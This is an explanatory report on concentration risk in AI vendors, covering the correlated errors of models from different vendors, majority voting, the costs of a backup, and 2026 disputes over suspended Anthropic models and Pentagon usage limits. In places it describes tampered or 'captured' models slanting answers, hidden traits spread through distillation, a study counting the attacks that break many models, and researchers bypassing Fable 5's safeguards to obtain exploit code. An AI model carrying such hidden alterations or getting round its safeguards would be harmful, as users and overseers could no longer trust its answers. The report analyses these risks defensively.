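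How the buyer divides the work also matters. If it assigns emails to the two models at random, it can compare their results, and a sudden gap between their refund approval rates would suggest that something is wrong with one of them. But each vendor then sees a sample of everything, which may be enough to learn a lot about the business. If the buyer gives legal work to one vendor and marketing to the other, each vendor sees less of the business, but the buyer can't compare the models on the same kind of work.

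The arrangement closest to N-version programming has several models answer the same question. For example, software could send a question to three models, accept any answer that at least two of them give, and refer the question to a person if no two agree. This offers the best protection against altering, because a captured model's wrong answer is accepted only if another model gives it too. Shared mistakes weaken this protection, as they do in N-version programming. The arrangement works best for short, definite answers, because two good essays can differ in almost every sentence.

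But asking several models makes observing easier, because every vendor sees every question. It can also make withholding easier if the buyer requires all the models to agree, because any one vendor can then stop the system by refusing service.

A regulator or industry body could cap any one model's share of a sector at a level low enough that the sector could cope with losing that model. It would have to define which products count as the same model, measure their shares, and find a way to move users when a model exceeds the cap.

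A share limit reduces the number of users one captor can cut off, observe or mislead, but it doesn't protect any particular user. A hospital that relies on one model still loses all its diagnostic software when that model fails. The limit is also hard to enforce, because dozens of products with different names may use the same model, and someone has to decide which customers must leave it. Ethereum uses persuasion and financial penalties to maintain its limits, but growing clients have still exceeded them.

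### Who is proposing diversity

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) argues that most AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, may come to run on a few underlying models. Its suggestions include using more varied agents and models, monitoring agents for correlated behavior, releasing updates gradually, and giving extra security to the systems that others depend on most.

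Gradual updates provide some diversity without a second vendor. If only 5 percent of users receive a new version in its first week, a harmful change that shows up during that week reaches few people, and the others can stay on the old version. This doesn't help if an intruder designs the change to take effect later.

Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the problem inside a single organization, in which a bank uses five AI agents adapted from the same model to detect fraud. Criminals find a pattern of wording that the model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the bank takes their agreement as a sign that the transactions are safe. Reid and colleagues explain that organizations build systems this way because identical agents are easier to maintain and predict, and making them different takes work.

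The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, recommends that governments buy a mix of large general models and small specialized ones, and consult several models on critical questions. The requirements would be strictest in national security, the courts and essential infrastructure. The post also proposes using chips from several makers, citing a Pentagon policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two factories to be able to make each critical electronic component.

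The Pentagon precedent is a better argument for keeping a backup model than for asking several models the same question, because two factories making the same design share its flaws. A second AI model may not have the first one's flaws, but it behaves differently, so it is much harder to swap in than a product from a second factory.

Financial regulators have mostly asked firms to understand and manage their dependence on AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, suggests ways to measure how critical an AI supplier is, how concentrated its market is and how easily customers could replace it.

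In June, the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. One is to manage concentration among suppliers and plan for business continuity (Linklaters, *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*). The final version, published in October, also has 12 practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). The FSB said in June that it did not intend them as an international standard or as a way to influence which technology a firm adopts. A bank could follow the practices by preparing a backup, but they don't limit any one model's share.

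National supervisors can apply more pressure. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. American regulators are asking banks, among other things, whether they use AI from China. There may be good security reasons for the question, but if it discourages banks from using Chinese models, they will have fewer alternatives outside American control.

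Some of the industry also wants more choice. In November the British trade association techUK published a paper on how more competition and choice in AI and cloud computing could help financial services grow, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). Some of the technology companies techUK represents would probably gain if customers bought from more suppliers.

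Some public buyers already contract with several vendors. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such contracts make switching easier, but they protect a particular task only if someone has tested a second model on it.

Smaller governments often buy together to save time. One state negotiates a contract, and other states and cities adopt it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) warns that this can lock many of them into the same terms, and that some state AI contracts last a decade or more. Its three main recommendations are standard contract clauses, closer review of riskier systems, and fact sheets from vendors. None of these requires a second vendor, but a shared contract could include several and make it easy to switch between them.

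### The cost of a second vendor

Independent figures on the cost of using several vendors are scarce. Pan cites one engineering team's report that testing prompts on more than one vendor's models added 20 to 30 percent to development time. Other teams would face the same kind of extra work. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so a team has to write and test each change for each model.

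Small differences in format can also break software. Pan describes an engineer who ran the same 50 prompts through six models. When asked to return only data in a standard format, one model added unwanted markings about a third of the time, and another nearly 40 percent of the time. AI coding agents can now do much of the adapting and testing, so the cost may be falling.

A buyer may also have to accept a weaker second model. Suppose the best model completes 95 of every 100 tasks and the next best completes 90. A company that splits its work equally between them completes 2.5 fewer tasks per 100 than it would with the best model alone. If it keeps the weaker model as a backup instead, it completes 5 fewer per 100, but only while the best model is cut off. However, if each model is better at some tasks, giving each task to the model that does it better can improve the results.

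Sending every question to three models roughly triples the bill. Having a second model check a random sample of answers is cheaper. If a company handles 10,000 requests a day and an intruder has altered 1 in 1,000 answers, a 5 percent sample will include an altered answer about once every two days. Someone still has to investigate when the models disagree, and a sample could easily miss an attack on a single customer.

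Spare capacity costs money too. If two vendors each have half the market and one stops, the other has to double its capacity to serve everyone. With five equal vendors, each of the remaining four needs only a quarter more. Vendors have little reason to leave that many expensive chips idle, so a plan for a large cut-off should also specify which users get served first.

Training several leading models means paying several times for similar work. Competing developers already do this, so a company that adds a second vendor causes little extra training. The cost matters more if a government funds a new model mainly to have another option. According to A-Team Insight, a trade publication, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has noted that large training costs can make suppliers hard to replace. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may reduce this problem.

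Pan advises that a small company should usually keep one vendor and write down how to switch by hand. Good reasons to add a second include a strict reliability promise to customers, a real difference in what the models can do, large savings, and a law about where data must stay.

### How much a backup is worth

Suppose a company would lose $100,000 a day if its AI model became unavailable, but only $20,000 a day if it had a backup. The backup saves it $80,000 for each day of a cut-off. If there is a 10 percent chance each year of an 18-day cut-off, the company can expect an average of 1.8 days a year without its main model. The most it should pay for the backup is therefore

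0.10 × 18 × ($100,000 − $20,000) = $144,000 a year

If the company spends $600,000 a year on developing the product, the 20 to 30 percent increase that Pan mentions would cost $120,000 to $180,000. The backup may or may not be worth that much. If the chance of a cut-off is only 5 percent, the backup is worth $72,000, well below its cost.

An untested backup is cheaper, but if it works only half the time, it is worth only $72,000. The company should then be willing to pay up to another $72,000 for tests that make it reliable.

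The company can often do better by protecting only its most urgent work. If a quarter of the product accounts for three quarters of the savings, a backup for that part is worth $108,000. That backup would cost $30,000 to $45,000 if its cost is proportional to the amount of work it covers.

A company that couldn't survive losing $1.8 million in an 18-day cut-off might sensibly pay more than $144,000.

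The calculation includes only the benefit to the company. Suppose the backup would also save its customers $60,000 for each day of a cut-off. It would then be worth $108,000 a year to them, and $252,000 a year to the company and its customers combined. If the backup costs $180,000, the company will decide against it unless customers pay more for reliability, even though the combined benefit exceeds the cost.

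### When a better model makes decisions worse

Relying on one model can harm other people even when the model works properly and nobody has captured it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked person still available.

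Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can each prefer to hire with the same algorithm, whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people on average if both used their own evaluators. The proof requires that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also requires that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

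A small invented example shows how this can happen. One of three applicants is excellent, and the other two are equally mediocre. A firm's own evaluator ranks the excellent applicant first two thirds of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 percent of the time. When either is wrong, the excellent applicant is equally likely to come second or last. These are the chances of hiring that person:

| | Firm A | Firm B | Either firm |
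|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 46% | 46% | 92% |
| Only firm A uses the algorithm | 54% | 41% | 95% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 45% | 90% |

When firm A adopts the algorithm, its chance rises and firm B's falls. Firm B can then raise its chance from 41 to 45 percent by adopting the algorithm too, but both firms end up slightly worse off than before either adopted it. If the shared ranking puts the excellent applicant last, neither firm hires that person, whereas with separate rankings, the other firm may still hire an applicant whom one firm ranks last. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

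The best result in the example comes when one firm uses the algorithm and the other doesn't, which is a reason to spread a sector's decisions over several models. But a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh the loss of independence. Two firms sharing the algorithm would do better than two firms using their own evaluators if it ranked the excellent applicant first more than about 83 percent of the time.

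*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) puts a limit on the harm. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) It proves that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, if each firm chooses the advice that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve.

The proof compares the firms' actual hires with the best possible arrangement. If at least half of the value in the best arrangement comes from people whom other firms have already hired, the actual hires are worth at least that much. Otherwise, more than half comes from people who are still available when each firm's turn comes, and the firms could expect to gain at least that much by changing their sources of advice. Since each firm has already chosen the source that is best for it, the actual hires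 must be worth at least that much too.

Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer "rather reassuring", although a loss of half would be very large. In the example the loss is small, because sharing the algorithm gives a 90 percent chance and the best possible is 95 percent. The guarantee also holds only if the advice is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. Someone who alters a model to favor certain applicants can break that condition, and the possible loss then grows with the bias. Protecting against such tampering therefore seems a stronger reason for diversity than avoiding the small loss of quality in normal use.

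Averages also don't show who gets hurt. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Picking on the Same Person* that when employers or lenders use systems with the same data or models, the same people may be turned down everywhere. Sharing saves them effort, but much of the harm falls on the people they reject.

### Too little diversity, too much fragmentation

Firms tend to diversify too little because much of the harm of a monoculture falls on others. A firm that adopts the most popular model benefits from its accuracy but has little reason to consider the harm to applicants who no longer get a second chance, or to a sector that becomes easier to disrupt. Countries, by contrast, can fragment too much, as in the doom loop that Clayton and colleagues describe, because each ignores the loss its exit causes the others.

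A government that bans foreign AI and tells every public agency to use one national model gives up the benefits of trade and still leaves its agencies dependent on a single system. Agencies that could choose from several domestic and foreign models would probably be safer, and the country would keep more of the benefits of trade.

Companies bear much of the loss when their own service stops, so many will pay for a backup even if no rule requires one. Such a rule is more justified for large banks and hospitals, because a failure there would harm many other people. Companies have less reason to pay for a second model to check for altered answers when the victims would be job applicants or borrowers, who may never find out why they were turned down. Rules that require diversity would probably do the most good in hiring and lending.

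## Do AI models from different vendors fail independently?

Like separately written programs, AI models from different vendors fail on the same tasks much more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. Combining models still prevents many failures, but the number of vendors is a poor predictor of how many it prevents.

### How often two models share a mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Helm (71 models and about 14,000 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models and about 12,000 questions). For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

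When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would agree a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have nine wrong options, the models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. One pair of models on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

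On Helm, two models' agreement was only 2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, but about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, a shared company added nearly 7 points and a shared architecture nearly 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. So on both leaderboards, the most accurate models, which buyers usually want, were more likely to share their mistakes.

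In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two models are wrong on exactly the same questions. In a test of 15 models on a mixture of subjects, the correlation averaged 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models in different families. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In a separate test, Chen asked one model the same questions repeatedly, and the correlation between its errors was 0.80.

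Suppose that each model is wrong on 10 percent of tasks. These correlations then imply the following:

| Two answers from | Error correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.80 | 8.2% |
| Different models in one family | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Models in different families | 0.46 | 5.1% |
| Models with unrelated errors | 0 | 1.0% |

The figures come from more than one test, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests using a different model helps more than making sure the model comes from a different family.

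If two models from different families are both wrong on 5.1 percent of tasks and give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, comparing their answers would miss errors on about 3 percent of tasks. That is much better than the 10 percent a buyer would get from one model, but about ten times the rate expected if the models failed independently and their wrong answers were random.

Having one model grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models overrated the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones from their own company, because a grader accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

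A more recent study, *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), found that sharing a vendor made even less difference to how much two models agreed. Six models judged Korean customer-support dialogues against written rules. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs from the same vendor scored 0.697 and pairs from different vendors 0.687 when the rules were in Korean. With English rules, both kinds of pair scored 0.745. This measure includes agreement on correct verdicts, so it is only indirect evidence of shared mistakes.

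### When every model is wrong

A buyer with many models also needs to know the co-failure rate, which is how often all of them are wrong on the same task. Any method that returns one of the models' answers, such as a majority vote or software that picks the best model for each task, is wrong whenever they all are. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed one minus the co-failure rate. If all the models are wrong on the same 5 of 100 tasks, the method can be right on at most 95. A system can do better only if it produces an answer that none of the models gave, for example by asking a person.

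Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers 330 problems from MATH-500, a test of competition mathematics. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2 percent. The best single model solved 83.6 percent, so even a perfect way of choosing among the 67 models' answers would have added only 11.2 percentage points.

Chen also calculated how often all the models should fail together, given the correlations between pairs. The prediction was 2.3 percent, less than half the actual rate. Correlations between pairs can't reveal the co-failure rate of a larger set, as a small example shows. Three models, X, Y and Z, face four equally common types of task, and these are the models that fail in two different cases:

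| Type of task | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | None |
| 2 | X | Y and Z |
| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | X and Y |

In both cases, each model fails on half of the tasks, and each pair of models fails together on a quarter. But all three fail together on a quarter of the tasks in case A and on none in case B.

Chen's explanation is that all the models fail on some of the same tasks. If these make up 3 percent of tasks, adding models can never bring the co-failure rate below 3 percent. A prediction based on pairs keeps falling toward zero as models are added, so it underestimates the rate by a growing margin. A simpler version of Chen's prediction was accurate for two models but too low by a factor of 2.5 for all 67. Pairwise correlations are probably good enough for a company that uses two or three models, but not for one that relies on having dozens to choose from.

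The 5.2 percent figure is based on only 17 problems, and Chen's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Some of those 17 may be grading errors, because a faulty answer key makes every model look wrong on the same problem. The best of Chen's 67 models solved only 83.6 percent, which is odd given that DeepSeek reported a score of 97.3 percent on MATH-500 for its R1 model in January 2025.

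Grading can greatly change such results. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked leading models from six developers 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. Under the original grading, the average correlation between models' failures was 0.43, and at least four of the six models failed on 47 percent of the questions that any of them got wrong. Sánchez then audited the grading program and found that it had rejected correct answers because their wording differed from the key. With provisional corrections, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the share of questions fell to 14 percent. Failures were positively correlated under both gradings, but Sánchez warns against treating either set of numbers as the true size of the effect.

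Multiple-choice tests can make co-failure look rarer than it is, because at least one model in a large set will usually guess correctly. If 20 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all are wrong is 0.3 percent. Chen found no question that all 52 models got wrong on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. But when models had to answer 79 of those questions without seeing the options, they all got the same 10 wrong, or 12.7 percent.

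In another of Chen's tests, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 hard programming problems. These results are probably a better guide to failures in companies' use of AI than the multiple-choice ones, because most of the work companies give to AI has no list of options.

### Why competitors' models are alike

Overlapping training data is one reason AI models from different vendors can fail in the same ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses using AI models to write and test software, adds that vendors sometimes start from the same base model or train on the outputs of each other's models, and that they check their models against the same tests.

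Models also give similar answers to questions that have no wrong answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than 20 developers to make free choices, such as naming a tree. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers. Among models that didn't choose ketchup as their condiment, 91 percent chose mustard. People also favor common answers, but the models' choices were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. Where developers had published models from several stages of training, the models shifted most toward the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses.

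*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found similar convergence in which sentences models select from a text. When picking 14 sentences from a typical 70-sentence document, two readers had about 4 in common, while two models had almost 9. Agreement between models rose with capability, well past the level of agreement between readers.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can make competitors' models more alike. DeepSeek, for example, has trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the outputs of R1. A buyer who chose a Qwen model and a Llama model for diversity could end up with two models trained on R1's outputs.

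Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether such student models share security weaknesses. They counted how many different attacks it takes to make most of the models in a set misbehave. A low number means the models share many weaknesses.

After they trained ten small models on R1's outputs, this number fell by 15 percent, while the models' individual resistance to attack fell by only 5 percent. Testing each model separately would have missed much of the damage. In a set of eight larger models from five developers, the average number of attacks needed to affect all of them fell from 5.4 to 4.1. These results compare the same models before and after training, so part of the change may come from the additional training rather than from sharing a teacher.

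Distillation might also let a captor affect other vendors' models. If someone altered a widely copied model, the models trained on its outputs could inherit the change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite earlier research in which distillation passed on traits that were not visible in the training data, so a vendor might not notice the change.

### AI agents in the same market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) argue that more vendors would not remove the main source of correlated behavior among AI agents. They studied agents trading in a simulated financial market. They split each agent's trades into a part that moves the price toward the asset's true value and a remainder, which may reflect habits, recent price trends or market commentary.

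If the agents' remainders are unrelated, one agent's unwarranted buying tends to cancel another's unwarranted selling. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's remainder, N the number of agents and ρ the average correlation between them. The variance of the average remainder is then

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding agents reduces the first term but not the second, so the risk can't fall below the second term. For the models that Ross and colleagues tested, this minimum was about half the variance of a single model, so even a very large number of them would steady the market only about as much as two independent models would.

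*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) makes a similar calculation for models that classify software. The verdicts of five models carried about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. But the calculation counts all agreement as dependence, including agreement on correct verdicts, so it probably understates how much the extra models added.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and compared all 21 pairs to find out what makes agents behave alike. The correlation between residuals rose with the models' general ability. Sharing a vendor had no significant effect, but the sample was too small to settle the matter. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four vendors, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same vendor.

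In simulated markets with accurate information, AI agents kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. In another experiment, every agent read commentary falsely claiming that the asset was worth much less than its fair-value estimate. Markets made up entirely of AI agents then had pricing errors five to seven times as large as markets made up entirely of random traders.

Each simulation used only one model, so none tested whether a mixture of vendors would have done better. In the theory, a mixture removes the correlation that comes from agents belonging to the same model family, but not the correlation that comes from their being in the same situation or reading the same information. Agents from ten vendors could all make the same bad trade if they believed the same false report, and giving them different sources would do more to prevent that than adding an eleventh vendor.

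### How much diversity still helps

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) updated Knight and Leveson's experiment by replacing the students with twelve AI models. The models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the researchers simulated majority votes among three or five programs.

A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 percent. If the programs had failed independently, it would have reached roughly 95 percent. Votes among programs from different models achieved a little over two fifths of the possible improvement, while votes among programs from a single model achieved less than 30 percent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes another experiment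 with a better result, in which a vote among three AI-written programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

Diversity works best when the models are about equally good. Chen compared a mixed group of similarly accurate models with repeated answers from the best single model. With three answers each, the mixed group was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average, and it scored higher in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data. On mathematics the advantage was 2 points, which could have been due to chance.

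Chen also tried all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, regardless of quality. On average, a majority vote scored 2 points lower than the best model in the group on the mixture of subjects and 10 points lower on the harder questions, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. A buyer might still accept a small loss in exchange for protection against an altered model, but 10 points would be a large loss.

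Models' errors are correlated, so a buyer choosing a group of models should consider which mistakes each model makes as well as how accurate it is. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, for true-or-false questions, the most accurate models would form the best group if their errors were independent. In one of its examples, a group with an average accuracy of 81 percent gets a question wrong because almost all its GPT models make the same error, while a more varied group with an average of 72 percent gets it right.

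### The dispute over monoculture

Kim and colleagues compared the models' agreement with random choice among the wrong answers, but that baseline is too low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 70 percent of mistakes on a question go to one option and 15 percent to each of the other two. When both are wrong, two models that err independently would choose the same answer 53.5 percent of the time, which is much closer to the 60 percent on Helm than the random baseline of a third.

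*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier study, reanalyzed both leaderboards using a baseline that allowed for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong answer. Most of the excess correlation on Helm disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. On HuggingFace, models with a common origin still formed clusters, which the researchers take as evidence of some monoculture.

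They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. The result depends on which models a researcher includes, too. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, questions that all of them missed looked hard, so the models appeared unrelated. The similarity became visible only after they added models from other companies that could answer some of those questions. If all the available models are alike, this method may therefore miss the similarity.

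The choice of baseline doesn't change how often a buyer's models fail together, because a question too hard for all of them still gets only wrong answers. But the cause of these shared failures affects what the buyer should do. If the task is too hard, the buyer needs a better model or a person. If the models share a gap in their training, a model with different training might help. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because models also give similar answers to easy requests, such as naming a tree.

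Researchers also disagree about how much harm monoculture does. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. They found that the models were similar but that people were rarely rejected by all of them with no recourse. Changing the prompt produced some variation even within one model.

Kim and colleagues got a more worrying result when they simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. Even with 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if employers had chosen applicants at random. Random choice is a poor standard for hiring, however, because good employers should often agree about who is unsuitable for the same job, and the 20 percent includes people whom every employer was right to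 reject.

Bommasani (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, worked out how hiring algorithms would have treated applicants who applied for every position. Applicants would have to apply widely to be sure a person considered them.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the critics overstate the problem. They doubt that a shared algorithm makes someone more likely to be shut out everywhere. But they accept that several algorithms provide better information than one, as long as the one is no better than the others. Chen's experiments with equally good models also suggest this.

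### What to measure instead of counting vendors

If a buyer's vendors don't depend on the same clouds or chips, they would all have to refuse service before the buyer had no model left. But the buyer can't tell from the number of vendors how often their models will be wrong at the same time.

Similarity between models is an advantage when one is a backup for the other, because it makes switching easier. But the best backup may be a poor choice for checking the other model's answers, because a buyer needs models that make different mistakes for that.

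Shared mistakes also matter less when a captor alters only one vendor's model, because the other vendors' models do not change unless they later learn from its outputs.

A company can test how well its models would check each other by running them on its own work. Suppose it gives three models 300 past tasks with known answers. All three are wrong on 9 tasks, or 3 percent, and the best model alone is right on 92 percent. By choosing among the three models' answers, the company could be right on at most 97 percent of these tasks, 5 points more than with the best model alone. Because there are only 9 shared failures, the true rate at which all three fail could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.6 percent.

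The company should also count the tasks on which at least two models give the same wrong answer, because a two-out-of-three vote would accept those errors. The test should use the same format as the real work, and someone should check the answer key wherever every model appears to fail. The test needn't cost much, since Chen's reported experiments cost about $270 in total.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a way to compare models on tasks that have no answer key. Tieman and Markou collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed as one file. They adjusted for how often each model used particular characters, so that the measure reflected the order of the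 text.

Pairs of models with fewer patterns in common also shared fewer mistakes on ten separate tests, even after Tieman and Markou accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Above-chance agreement on wrong answers was about half as high for the most different pairs as for the most similar. The overall correlation was weak, at about −0.2, so the method is more useful for choosing which models to test than for replacing the test.

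Buyers should also ask vendors which base model they started from and whose outputs they trained on. They should repeat their tests after major updates. *The One-Word Census* found that successive versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen moved closer to the common answers, while Claude's fifth generation moved away.

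## Who can still cut off AI access when there are several vendors?

Two models can replace each other when one becomes unavailable, even if they make many of the same mistakes. Two disputes in 2026 tested this. In June, a U.S. order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. At the time, the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic's models in its own systems, a process of about seven months. Other models were available in both cases, but most came from companies under the same government.

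### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations for defending against cyberattacks.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from using both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The script received its last answer at 9:57 and an error message at 9:59,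 about four and a half hours after the order arrived.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic ran the same test on other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic argued that if the government treated every such finding this way, leading developers could release almost nothing new. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the bypass look minor.

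Anthropic directed users to Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not cover. New sessions in its products ran on that model or on the customer's chosen default, according to 9to5Mac, while sessions already using Fable 5 ended with an error. Software that called Fable 5 directly also got errors until developers switched it to another model.

Falling back on the same vendor's older model requires no new contract and probably little rewriting of prompts. But this fallback worked only because the order named just two models. If the government had barred foreigners from everything Anthropic sells, a foreign company with no other vendor would have lost its AI service that evening.

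Because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, few businesses could have come to depend on it. Most customers lost an improvement they had barely begun to use. Losing a model after building on it for two years would be much worse.

It is harder to tell how many customers switched vendors. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions paying customers "routed elsewhere", but that could include customers routed to Opus 4.8, another Claude model. A fall in Fable 5's traffic would not show how many switched vendors either, because it would include both people who moved to another Claude model and people who left for OpenAI or Google.

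Some companies first had to find out whether they used the suspended models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check whether their sales platforms and coding tools could call Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and whether a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model. It also advised them to record any substitute they had used.

### What Anthropic conceded

The government restored access in steps. On June 26 it allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1 and was due to return later to the cloud companies that also sell it.

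By then Anthropic had added a newly trained classifier to the product, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, to stop the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Users see a notice when this happens, and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead.

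The company also committed to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a common security standard for the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests. The Next Web interpreted Lutnick's conditions as requirements for getting back online. That is plausible, although Anthropic had already cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years and might have offered some of this anyway.

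Anthropic had little room to refuse because, as an American company, it is subject to American law. Its customers could leave, but they had no part in negotiating what they would get back. The government first withheld the model, and customers eventually received an altered version.

The change was public and made for safety reasons, so it was very different from secretly slanting a model's answers. But a government that can suspend a product until its maker changes it could also ask for changes that users would never hear about.

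A second American vendor would have given customers only partial protection. DW reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Customers could move to an older OpenAI model, but they couldn't count on getting either company's newest model.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024 and had contracts with four AI developers by mid-2025. But until early 2026, only Anthropic's system could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The other three contracts were little help with classified work until another model passed the security reviews.

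The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with Claude. In the fall of 2025, officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

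In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that an Anthropic executive afterward asked Palantir, a military software supplier, whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic described the question as routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, saw it as a warning that the software might fail or refuse a request during the next operation. According to Fortune (2026), Michael recalled telling Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

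On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out.

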